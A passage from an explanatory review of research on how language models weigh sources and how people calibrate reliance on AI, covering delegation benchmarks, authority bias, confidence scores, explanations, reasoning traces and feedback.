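| | All three choices optimal | Unnecessary checks (out of 32) |
|---|---|---|
| **GPT-5.6 Sol** | 96.9% | 0 |
| **Gemini 3.8 Flash** | 81.5% | 26 |
| **DeepSeek V4.1 Flash** | 77.8% | 5 |
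| **GPT-6 Luna** | 74.7% | 13 |
| **Claude Sonnet 5** | 62.3% | 29 |
| **Claude Haiku 4.5** | 58.3% | 21 |
| **Qwen3.8 27B** | 56.5% | 14 |

The scores for DeepSeek and Qwen partly reflect the format of their answers. A reply that the researchers' software couldn't read counted as an error and ended the scenario. The number of unplayed stages implies that at least 41 of DeepSeek's 77 errors and at least 49 of Qwen's 158 were unreadable replies.

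Six of the seven models bought unnecessary checks, 108 in total. In 61 cases, the result could not have reduced later costs. The other checks saved something on average, but less than their price. In one scenario, every model except Sol bought a check that cost 0.30 and saved only 0.046 on average. The mistake raised the total expected cost by just 2.5%, so a model can make many such errors without doing much harm.

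Sonnet seems to have been more willing to gather information about its partner when the action looked like a check. In 15 scenarios, the best first move cost slightly more at the time but showed how well the partner did the work, which helped with later decisions. Sonnet made that move once. Seven of those scenarios had a counterpart in which Sonnet could buy similar information as an audit, and it did so every time.

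Models could also respond to evidence in the right direction but by the wrong amount. In one scenario, the best policy was to keep a basic contract after a partner's success and move to a more expensive performance contract after a failure. Gemini and Sonnet chose the performance contract after a success and an even safer one after a failure. A test that checked only whether they became more cautious after a failure would have missed this error.

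In 24 scenarios, Chu and Huang also gave the models the exact probabilities implied by the evidence so far. Luna then corrected four wrong decisions but changed three right ones to wrong, and Haiku corrected six and changed five to wrong. The models therefore struggled partly with choosing an action, even when they had the right probabilities.

The benchmark's main limitation is that its instructions state how reliable the partner is likely to be and the penalty for each failure. A model reading a web page about drug interactions has no such figures. Sol's score is good evidence that it can act sensibly when told how reliable a partner is, but doesn't show that it can estimate reliability itself. Each model also went through each scenario only once, so the results don't show how much its choices vary between runs.

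### How much a label changes a model's answer

Without accuracy figures, a model may rely on how a source is described. In *Who Do LLMs Trust?*, Bajaj and Tiganj (2026) asked four models yes-or-no questions and told them how one, three, five or nine others had answered. The prompt described these others as friends, experts or other language models. Their answers were unanimous and, by design, right only half the time. The table shows how often the models gave the wrong answer when nine others had supposedly given it.

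| | Nine experts | Nine other language models |
|---|---|---|
| **Reading comprehension** | 36.5% | 16.0% |
| **Multi-step reasoning** | 39.0% | 15.5% |
| **Moral judgement** | 63.9% | 38.7% |

Friends had about the same influence as other language models. With no outside answers, the models got roughly 11% of the reading questions wrong. The nine language models raised that error rate by only about 5 percentage points, while the experts raised it by about 25.

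When one expert and one language model disagreed, the tested models seldom changed their original answer, but 81% to 95% of the changes they made were towards the expert. When a friend took the expert's place, only 28% to 40% of the changes were towards the friend. The models preferred experts even though, as the previous sections described, LLM judges may favour writing that resembles their own.

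It would be unfair to call all of this over-reliance. Nine real experts who agreed independently would be strong evidence. The models could not know that the experts in this study were right only half the time because, as Bajaj and Tiganj acknowledge, the design gave them no chance to learn how reliable a source was. The evidence of over-reliance is strongest on reading comprehension, where the models had the passage and could check the answer.

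Models also defer more to people with more stated expertise. In *Who Endorsed It?*, Mammen, Joswin and Venkitachalam (2026) added to exam questions a line in which someone endorsed an answer. Without an endorsement, a small version of the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1 got 54% of one set of medical questions right. It got 92% right when a "board-certified physician" endorsed the correct answer and 19% when the physician endorsed a wrong one. When a first-year student endorsed a wrong answer, its accuracy was only 2 points lower than without an endorsement.

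Mammen and colleagues call this authority bias, but deferring to the physician would improve the model's accuracy if physicians were right often enough. If p is the share of endorsements that are correct, the model's accuracy would be 19 + 73p per cent, which exceeds 54% when p is above about 0.48. Physicians would probably be right more often than that on most medical exam questions. The greater danger is that anyone can type "a physician thinks the answer is B", and the model cannot confirm it.

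Yang and colleagues found that explicit information about reliability had much less effect. They attached reliability scores to the altered search results and told six models to take them into account. The models repeated the false answer 73.7% of the time when the score was 0.95 and 71.5% when it was 0.10. Using the words "High" and "Low" instead of numbers made a slightly larger difference, 74.9% against 70.3%. In Lee and See's terms, the models' resolution was poor.

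### Asking a model whom it trusts

Bo, Mok and Anderson (2026), in *Language Models Exhibit Inconsistent Biases Towards Algorithmic Agents and Human Experts*, compared how much models said they trusted different sources with what the models did. In mid-2024 they asked eight models to rate, from 1 to 100, their trust in a human expert and an algorithm on 27 tasks. Every model rated the human experts higher on average, by 5 to 31 points.

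They then showed the models ten past predictions by an expert and an algorithm on each of six tasks, along with the true outcomes, and asked them to bet an imaginary $100 on one of the two. One predictor had been right 90% of the time and the other 50%. The researchers repeated both experiments in January 2026 with six newer models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4.5. The table gives the estimated chance of betting on the better predictor in a typical task, based on the researchers' statistical models.

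| | Human was better | Algorithm was better |
|---|---|---|
| **Smaller models, 2024** | 31% | 78% |
| **Larger models, 2024** | 68% | 97% |
| **Smaller models, 2026** | 93% | 98% |
| **Larger models, 2026** | 96% | Over 99% |

The smaller models of 2024 usually bet on the algorithm even when the human had done much better. By 2026 this bias had nearly disappeared, and the remainder was not quite statistically significant. The average gap between the models' stated ratings of the human and the algorithm also changed, to nearly zero, but all six newer models rated the algorithm above the human more often than the reverse.

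Bo and colleagues measured the inconsistency by dividing how often a model favoured the human in its ratings by how often it bet on the human. In 2024 the ratio was above 1 for every model, with a median of 2.62, and in 2026 it was below 1 for every model. But a ratio other than 1 doesn't prove a model is inconsistent. The human was the better predictor in half of the bets, so a model that rated humans higher on every task and always bet correctly would have a ratio of 2. A model could reasonably rate cardiologists higher in general and still bet against one with a poor record. The better evidence is that models rated humans higher and then bet against humans who had the better record.

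Kawada and Kellis (2026), in *Evidence Integration in Large Language Models*, found a sharper conflict between how models judge an answer and how they use it. They asked models whether a proposed answer was correct, and in separate trials gave them the same answer as outside evidence while they solved the problem. On logic problems, models that had correctly rejected a proposed answer still adopted it 93% to 100% of the time.

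A model's stated trust in a source is therefore weak evidence that it will follow that source, much as people's trust ratings were weak evidence of their behaviour. The evidence also goes out of date, since the models' stated preference shifted between 2024 and 2026. A hospital that wants to know whether a model will accept faulty lab results should test it with some.

### Do models adjust their reliance by subject?

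None of these studies directly tests whether a model relies on a source more in the domains where that source is more accurate. One pair of cases in Chu and Huang's benchmark comes close. The partner succeeds on the first job in X and then either succeeds or fails in Y, and the model has to decide whether to delegate the last job in X. It should delegate either way, because it is told that the two domains are independent. This is one of five pairs in the benchmark in which the best choice stays the same. Five models got all five pairs right, and Haiku and Qwen each got four. But the models didn't have to work out how closely the domains are related, which is the hard part for a user of a real system.

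Other studies show that models' reliance varies by domain, but not that the variation is sensible. *When Expert Disagreement Hurts* (2026) reports how often models reversed their answers after a disagreement labelled as an expert's. Five models did so in 22.7% of medical cases, 18.7% of legal ones and 8.8% of scientific ones, although their first answers were about equally accurate in all three fields. Four newer models, tested on a smaller set of questions, reversed less often in medicine (5.4%) than in science (8.3%) or law (9.4%). To judge these rates, one would also need to know how often the experts were right in each field.

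Kawada and Kellis tested twelve models in eight domains and measured how much weight each model gave its original leanings after seeing an outside answer. A model that combined the two correctly would give its own leanings a weight of 1, like the weight on a radiologist's own odds in the earlier formula. In arithmetic the weight was between 0.20 and 0.65, so the models discounted their own views too heavily. The weight depended on the combination of model and domain. They attribute this to the model receiving the evidence rather than to a general level of trust in the source, so it doesn't show that models defer less where a source is weaker.

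*Can LLM User-Proxies Stand In for Humans in Reliance Measurement?* (2026) had models play users deciding whether to rely on an AI agent, and varied the subject in the agent's label separately from the subject of the question. When the agent sounded confident, Qwen 72B relied on it 21.1 points more with a mathematics label than with a law label, averaged over the questions, while Mistral Small relied on it 0.4 points less. These differences measure the effect of the label, and a model could respond strongly to labels while ignoring how often the agent was right.

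Models have some ability to judge which sources are reliable. In *Epistemic Context Learning* (2026), most models could identify the most reliable of four peers from the peers' past answers more than 90% of the time on a broad set of academic questions. On a harder set, two small models did so 40% to 52.5% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. But a single track record for each source may not be enough, since *BaRe-Mem* (2026) found that which of six adviser models was most reliable depended strongly on the task.

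Suppose one adviser is right 95% of the time on grammar and 60% on drug interactions, while another is right 75% of the time on grammar and 85% on drug interactions. If questions on the two subjects are equally common, a model that keeps one overall score for each adviser will always follow the second, whose average is 80% against 77.5%. If it kept separate scores for each subject, it could follow the first on grammar and the second on drug interactions, and be right 90% of the time. Researchers could test for this by giving models such advisers and showing them how often each was right on each subject. They could then swap each adviser's accuracies between the subjects to rule out a general preference for advice on one subject.

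## What helps people tell when to rely?

Companies and researchers have tried to improve people's reliance on AI with disclaimers, explanations, confidence scores, extra steps and feedback. Some of these aids mainly make people follow the AI more or less often, whether it is right or wrong. A better aid improves discrimination, which means people accept more of the AI's right answers without accepting more of its wrong ones, or reject more of its wrong answers without rejecting more of its right ones.

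Suppose an AI system answers 80 out of 100 questions correctly, and people accept 90% of its right answers and 70% of its wrong ones. If a warning lowers both rates by 20 percentage points, people accept 4 fewer wrong answers but reject 16 more right ones. If a mark beside doubtful answers lowered only the second rate by the same amount, people would accept 4 fewer wrong answers without rejecting any more right ones. A study that counted only accepted wrong answers would find the two aids equally good. The warning would be worthwhile mainly on subjects where people do better than the AI on their own.

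### Disclaimers and highlighting

A disclaimer that appears with every answer can't show which answers are wrong. At best, it prompts people to check more of them. In *The Transparency Trap*, Todkar (2026) tested disclaimers on 52 people, who each read about ten short pieces of advice on finance, health or AI. Some of the advice had no disclaimer, and the rest had one in small type, in bold type or in a banner at the top. On average, they rated their trust in the advice 3.94 out of 5. The disclaimer's position made no significant difference to how much they said it had influenced them.

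But that last question seems to have measured very little. People who saw no disclaimer still rated its influence at 3.12 out of 5, compared with 3.26 for people who saw the banner. The study also didn't compare right advice with wrong advice or observe how people used the advice, so it is weak evidence about reliance. In written comments, some participants said that a disclaimer made the AI seem honest about its limits. If that reaction is common, a disclaimer could increase trust in the answers it warns about.

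Highlighting critical passages, which could make errors easier to find, had no significant effect on people's trust in one study of AI-generated health information. Ahmed, Leroy and colleagues (2026), in *Trust in Generative AI for Health Information Consumption*, showed 338 people this information beside the text it came from. Some people saw correct information and others saw incorrect information, and some saw the critical parts highlighted. People trusted the correct information more than the incorrect information.

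People who said they depended more on generative AI were worse at telling correct information from incorrect information. With each extra point on the dependency scale, the gap in trust between the two shrank by about 0.4 points. Depending on AI may make people less careful, but careless readers may also come to depend on AI more. Ahmed and colleagues measured trust, not reliance, so some of these readers might have checked a worrying claim before acting on it.

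### Explanations that persuade

As Passi and colleagues noted, people often treat fluency and length as signs of accuracy, and a language model's explanations are usually both fluent and long. *Evaluating the False Trust Engendered by LLM Explanations* (Palod, Biswas and Kambhampati, 2026) describes two earlier studies of this. In 2025, Steyvers and colleagues found that people overestimated the accuracy of models' answers when they saw the models' usual explanations. The same year, Sunnie Kim and colleagues found that explanations increased reliance on both right and wrong answers. Bansal and colleagues had reported the same pattern in 2021, using the law-school admission questions described earlier.

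Palod and colleagues tested several kinds of explanation on high-school graduates, who could follow a scientific argument but probably couldn't solve the problems themselves. The participants, in five groups of 25, judged answers to eight difficult mathematics, physics and chemistry problems from an Indian engineering entrance exam. The answers came from DeepSeek R1, a reasoning model, and half of them were wrong. Participants earned 25 cents each time they correctly judged whether an answer was right.

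One group saw only the model's answers. Other groups also saw an argument for the answer, arguments for and against it, the model's reasoning trace (the text it generates before it answers), or a summary of the trace.

| | Accepted when right | Accepted when wrong | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 60.4% | 54.2% | 6.2 points |
| **Argument for the answer** | 74.0% | 58.0% | 16.0 points |
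| **Summary of the reasoning** | 66.0% | 51.0% | 15.0 points |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 75.0% | 54.0% | 21.0 points |
| **Arguments for and against** | 67.7% | 46.9% | 20.8 points |

In the last column, full traces helped people tell right answers from wrong ones as much as the two-sided explanation did, although Palod and colleagues conclude that only the two-sided explanation really helped. People who saw full traces accepted many more right answers and about as many wrong ones. The two-sided explanation led to the lowest acceptance of wrong answers, which matters more when errors are serious. But each group judged only about 100 right answers and 100 wrong ones, so all of these differences could be due to chance.

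People were poor judges of whether a reasoning trace had helped them. When they rated a trace as helpful, they judged the answer to be right 87% of the time, and 56% of their judgements were correct. When they rated a trace as unhelpful, they judged the answer to be right 36% of the time, and 67% of their judgements were correct. A company that chose its explanations by asking users which ones they found helpful could therefore end up with the most persuasive ones.

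### Do reasoning traces help people solve problems?

In *Explaining Too Much?*, Fernandes, Buschek and colleagues (2026) ran a larger experiment that asked 559 people in the United States to solve ten logical-reasoning problems of the kind American law schools use for admissions. Participants had to consult an AI chatbot at least once on each problem and gave their own final answers. The researchers chose problems on which the AI was right only half the time.

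| | Problems solved (out of 10) | Own estimate | Trust in the AI (out of 5) | Average time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Answer only** | 6.18 | 7.92 | 3.61 | 43 minutes |
| **Summary of the reasoning** | 6.11 | 8.07 | 3.83 | 59 minutes |
| **Full reasoning trace** | 5.46 | 7.91 | 3.80 | 51 minutes |

Summaries raised trust without improving performance. People who saw full traces performed worse, but thought they had done as well as everyone else. All three groups were slightly more confident in their right answers than in their wrong ones, by 5 to 7 points on a 100-point scale, and this gap did not differ significantly between groups. So neither summaries nor full traces made people noticeably better at recognising their own mistakes.

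The result for full traces needs some caution because they came from gpt-oss-20b, an open OpenAI model, while the other two groups used GPT-5, which doesn't reveal its full traces. Both models got the same number of problems right, but one may have given clearer explanations or handled follow-up questions better. People in the full-trace group also had to press a button to see the AI's final answer. The comparison between summaries and answers alone is easier to interpret because both groups used GPT-5. But the extra 16 minutes for summaries is partly due to the experiment's design, since people who saw a trace also had to answer several questions about it.

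### When an explanation makes checking cheap

Vasconcelos, Jörke and colleagues (2022) argued in *Explanations Can Reduce Overreliance on AI Systems During Decision-Making* that many explanations fail to reduce over-reliance because checking them takes as much work as doing the task. For example, someone who has to read a passage to answer a question gains little from an explanation that is just as hard to read. An explanation should reduce over-reliance if it makes checking easy enough to be worth doing.

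They tested this with mazes that had four possible exits. A simulated AI suggested an exit and was right 80% of the time. Some of the 340 people in the first study saw only the suggestion, while others also saw the AI's route drawn on the maze. When the suggestion was wrong, the route passed through a wall, so people could find the error by following the route.

The drawn route made no clear difference on small and medium mazes. On the largest mazes, which were 50 squares wide and took much longer to solve unaided, people who saw the route accepted fewer wrong suggestions. Their overall accuracy also rose, so they hadn't simply become more suspicious. In a second study, people who got the route as a written list of directions ("left, up, right") accepted about as many wrong suggestions as they did with no explanation. The list described the same route, but checking it against the maze took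 much more effort.

The researchers then made the errors as obvious as they could, by changing the colour of the route after it went through a wall. None of the 15 people who saw this version accepted a wrong suggestion, but each saw only three wrong suggestions, so the true rate of accepting them could still be several per cent. In another study, people accepted fewer wrong suggestions when a correct answer earned them 50 cents rather than 1 cent, which fits the idea that they weigh the effort of checking against what they could lose.

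This helps to explain why the misleading medical explanations in the trial with students were so harmful. A false statement about a disease looks the same as a true one to somebody who doesn't know the subject, so the students had nothing like a line going through a wall to show them an error. The woman with the painkiller had the same problem, since an explanation of how two drugs interact would only have given her more claims she couldn't check. Explanations are therefore likely to improve reliance most on subjects where people already have some way to spot errors.

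Links to sources might make checking easier in other subjects. Palod and colleagues report that, in the study by Sunnie Kim and colleagues, sources and inconsistencies in the explanations both reduced reliance on wrong answers. But a link helps only if the page supports the claim and somebody opens it, and the audits and browsing records described earlier suggest that both conditions often fail. People may not read on-screen explanations carefully either. *Can AI Explanations Make You Change Your Mind?* (2025) reports that participants often spent little time on them.

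### Confidence scores

A confidence score beside each answer, such as "90% sure", could help people tell right answers from wrong ones without checking them, if the score is higher when the AI is right. In *Too Sure for Our Own Good* (2026), Fregosi, Vicente and colleagues tested confidence ratings that met this condition and ratings that didn't. They asked 184 people to solve 20 logic puzzles, each with five possible answers. After choosing an answer, participants saw a simulated AI's suggestion and its stated confidence (high, moderate or slight). They could then change their answer.

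The AI was right on half of the puzzles. On eight puzzles its confidence matched the result, so it was either highly confident and right or slightly confident and wrong. On seven it was the other way round, and on the other five it was moderately confident. People's accuracy rose by 20 percentage points on the puzzles where the AI's confidence matched the result, but by only 2 points where it didn't.

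Most of the harm from misleading labels seems to have come from people rejecting the AI's right answers. When people started with a wrong answer and the AI was right, they corrected themselves more often than not if it was highly confident, but usually stayed wrong if it was only slightly confident. Highly confident wrong suggestions also did some damage, but people who started with the right answer still kept it more often than they gave it up.

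The comparison is imperfect because the matching and misleading labels appeared on different puzzles, always in the same order. The first three puzzles also had no wrong or misleading suggestions, which may have led people to take the labels more seriously. Even so, the experiment shows that people will use a simple label to decide when to follow an AI, whether or not the label is accurate.

Fregosi and colleagues call the matching labels "calibrated", but their standard is stricter than the usual one. The AI was right half the time, so it would have been perfectly calibrated in the usual sense if it had put its confidence at 50% on every puzzle. But people could not have used that number to tell its right answers from its wrong ones, because it would have been the same for both.

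An older study by Zhang, Liao and Bellamy (2020) shows why that difference matters. People relied on an AI more when its confidence was above 80% and were more sceptical when it was below 60%. The scores helped them set a suitable level of reliance for each confidence range. But as Palod and colleagues describe the results, people's decisions did not become more accurate, because they couldn't tell right answers from wrong ones with similar scores.

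### Calibrated on average, misleading on one subject

Confidence scores can be calibrated over all of a system's answers and still be miscalibrated on each subject. Suppose a tool answers 200 questions about grammar and 200 about drug interactions. On each subject, it gives 100 answers at 90% confidence and 100 at 70%. The table shows how often those answers are right.

| Stated confidence | Grammar | Drug interactions | Both subjects |
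|---|---|---|---|
| **90%** | 98% | 82% | 90% |
| **70%** | 84% | 56% | 70% |

The tool is underconfident on grammar and overconfident on drug interactions. These errors cancel out, so a developer who tested it on all 400 questions would find it perfectly calibrated at both confidence levels. Someone who accepts its answers about drugs at 90% confidence would expect one in ten to be wrong, but nearly one in five will be.

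Within each subject, the scores still help users decide which answers to check. Drug answers scored at 90% are right much more often than those scored at 70%, so a user with time for only a few checks should start with the 70% answers. However, the scores lead her to rely too much on drug answers overall. To correct this, the developer would have to test each subject separately and display 82% in place of 90% on questions about drugs.

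The cancellation also depends on the mix of questions. If three-quarters of them were about drugs, only 86% of the answers given with 90% confidence would be right, even though the tool would be the same. A hospital that uses a general-purpose model mainly for medicine therefore can't rely on calibration figures from a broad test.

Real models may well have this problem. A 2024 study by Xiong and colleagues, which Palod and colleagues cite, found that language models were often overconfident when asked to state their confidence, particularly on tasks that needed specialised knowledge. Newer models may do better, but if the pattern persists, stated confidence will be most misleading on the subjects where users are least able to notice.

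### Answering first and other forcing steps

Designers can also change the procedure to make people think before they accept an answer. Psychologists call such steps "cognitive forcing functions". They include making people answer before they see the AI's suggestion, making them wait for it, and showing it only when they ask.

In *To Trust or to Think* (2021), Buçinca, Malaya and Gajos found that forcing steps reduced over-reliance more than explanations alone. The benefit was greater for people who enjoy effortful thinking, so the steps may help least the people who most need prompting to think. According to Vasconcelos and colleagues, the steps also made people follow fewer of the AI's correct suggestions, so at least part of the effect was lower reliance overall, like that of the stern warning in the first example. People also performed best with the versions they liked and trusted least,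 which gives companies a reason not to offer them.

A more recent experiment found the opposite effect on over-reliance. Spillner, Ringe and colleagues (2026), in *Not All Trust is the Same*, asked 298 people to imagine working in a university support office. Participants read the records of 15 real students and predicted which would drop out. A simulated AI also made a prediction for each student, and 11 of its predictions were correct. Half of the participants saw the AI's prediction immediately, and the others had to record their own first.

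People who answered first had about 58% higher odds of accepting the AI's wrong predictions, which would raise an acceptance rate of 40% to 51%. Their overall agreement with the AI rose less, and that rise could be due to chance. Answering first therefore doesn't seem to have helped people tell right predictions from wrong ones, and it may have made them worse at it. It also took longer, 16.4 minutes on average compared with 13.8.

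Spillner and colleagues suggest that people who had already worked on a case were more open to the AI's prediction about it. The result may also depend on the particular cases, since all participants saw the same four wrong predictions. The decisions did not affect real students, and participants learned only at the end whether they had been right.

Other comparisons of the two procedures give mixed results. Spillner and colleagues cite a 2022 study in which veterinary radiologists agreed with an AI less often if they had recorded their own reading first. They also cite Green and Chen (2019), who found that answering first improved the accuracy of people working with an AI. In the rearrest experiment that Guo and colleagues reanalysed, answering first improved the level of reliance but not discrimination. Answering first can raise or lower reliance, and there is little evidence that it improves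 discrimination. Teachers who record their own mark before they see an AI's, as suggested earlier, can test the AI fairly, but their final marks won't necessarily be better.

Forcing steps may work better if they direct people to a specific weakness. *An Experimental Comparison of Cognitive Forcing Functions for Execution Plans* (2026) tested several steps on 214 people who reviewed an AI's plan for a writing task before the AI carried it out. A step about the plan's assumptions reduced over-reliance the most, without increasing mental effort. But participants thought a different step, based on "what if" questions, was more helpful, so asking them which step helped would have favoured a less effective one, as with the reasoning traces.

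Palod and colleagues cite a 2025 study by Bo, Wan and Anderson that tested several kinds of intervention to reduce over-reliance on language models. Like the stern warning, these interventions reduced over-reliance but did not improve appropriate reliance.

### Alerts in place of answers

An AI system can also direct people's attention without telling them what to do. Poulidis, Ge and colleagues tested this in *Action vs. attention signals for human-AI collaboration* (2025) with about 300 chess players from 55 countries, including 36 with master titles. In some games, an AI showed players the best move at certain critical moments. In others, it only marked the moment as critical. In the rest, players had no help.

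Getting an alert or seeing the best move helped players choose better moves at critical moments, and seeing the move helped more. But after the AI had shown them a move, they made more mistakes on later moves and took longer to decide. Poulidis and colleagues call this effect "uncharted waters", because players found themselves in positions they hadn't planned for. A player who copies a strong move may not know the idea behind it. Players who got only an alert played better on later moves too.

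An alert alone gave expert players more than 70% of the benefit of seeing the best move, while weaker players got less from it and often needed to see the move itself. A bare alert is probably most useful to people who can solve the problem once they know it is there.

Unlike in most uses of AI, the chess program's advice was almost always right. Players had no reason to reject it, so the experiment doesn't show whether alerts help people tell right answers from wrong ones. It does show a drawback of relying on correct advice, which the measures of over-reliance described earlier would not detect. For the woman with the painkiller, an alert that the two drugs might interact could have been safer than an answer, because she could have asked a pharmacist. But she would have had to wait for an answer, and a tool that gave such alerts about every drug would soon produce the cry-wolf effect.

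### Feedback and accuracy figures for each subject

Feedback on whether the AI was right is one of the best-supported ways to help people tell when to rely on it. In the experiments described earlier, feedback helped Jones and colleagues' participants learn which assistant to follow. Shaw and Nave's participants, who were given feedback and also paid for right answers, got better at judging a single chatbot's answers.

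Outside a laboratory, most people never learn whether an answer about drugs or tax law was right. Published accuracy figures could replace that feedback, but for a general-purpose model they need to be broken down by subject.

Suppose a tool is right on 94% of yes-or-no questions about grammar and 62% of those about drug interactions, while a user is right on 82% and 70%. She asks about both equally often and can't tell which individual answers are wrong. If she sees only the tool's overall accuracy, 78%, she will compare it with her own average of 76% and follow the tool every time. If she sees the tool's accuracy on each subject, she will follow it on grammar and keep her own answers on drug interactions, which raises her accuracy from 78% to 82%.

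The separate figures help her decide how much to rely on the tool for each subject, but they don't help her tell its right answers from its wrong ones within a subject. She now ignores every answer about drugs that contradicts hers, including the correct ones. She also has to know her own accuracy, and the overestimates in the study by Fernandes and colleagues suggest that people may misjudge theirs. Someone who thought she answered 96% of grammar questions correctly would ignore a tool that could have corrected her.

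*Who Should I Trust* (2023) tested a more precise version of this comparison, using estimates of how likely the person and the AI each were to be right in a given case. One method showed people both estimates, and the other two used them to change the procedure or how the AI made its recommendation. Overall, the three methods reduced excessive trust in the AI without making people trust it too little, and people made better decisions with its help. These results are encouraging, but in ordinary use it is difficult to estimate a person's chance of being right about a question she has never answered before.

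Users can read an accuracy figure in a few seconds, so most of the work falls to whoever tests the system. Feedback demands more of users, since they have to make enough decisions to learn from, and some of their early ones will be wrong. A company could reduce that burden by giving users practice questions whose answers it already knows. It would need separate questions for each subject, because a user who practised only on grammar could apply her new confidence to medicine.

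The benefits of any of these aids may also fade. The experiments on mazes, science problems, logical reasoning and student records each lasted about 15 minutes to an hour, so they can't show whether people would behave the same way after months of use. People may stop noticing a confidence label once it becomes familiar, or learn to click through a forcing step without thinking. What they learn from feedback could last longer, but could also become outdated. Someone who has learned that a tool is bad at tax law will probably keep avoiding it for tax after the company replaces the model, unless she sees new figures or tests it again.
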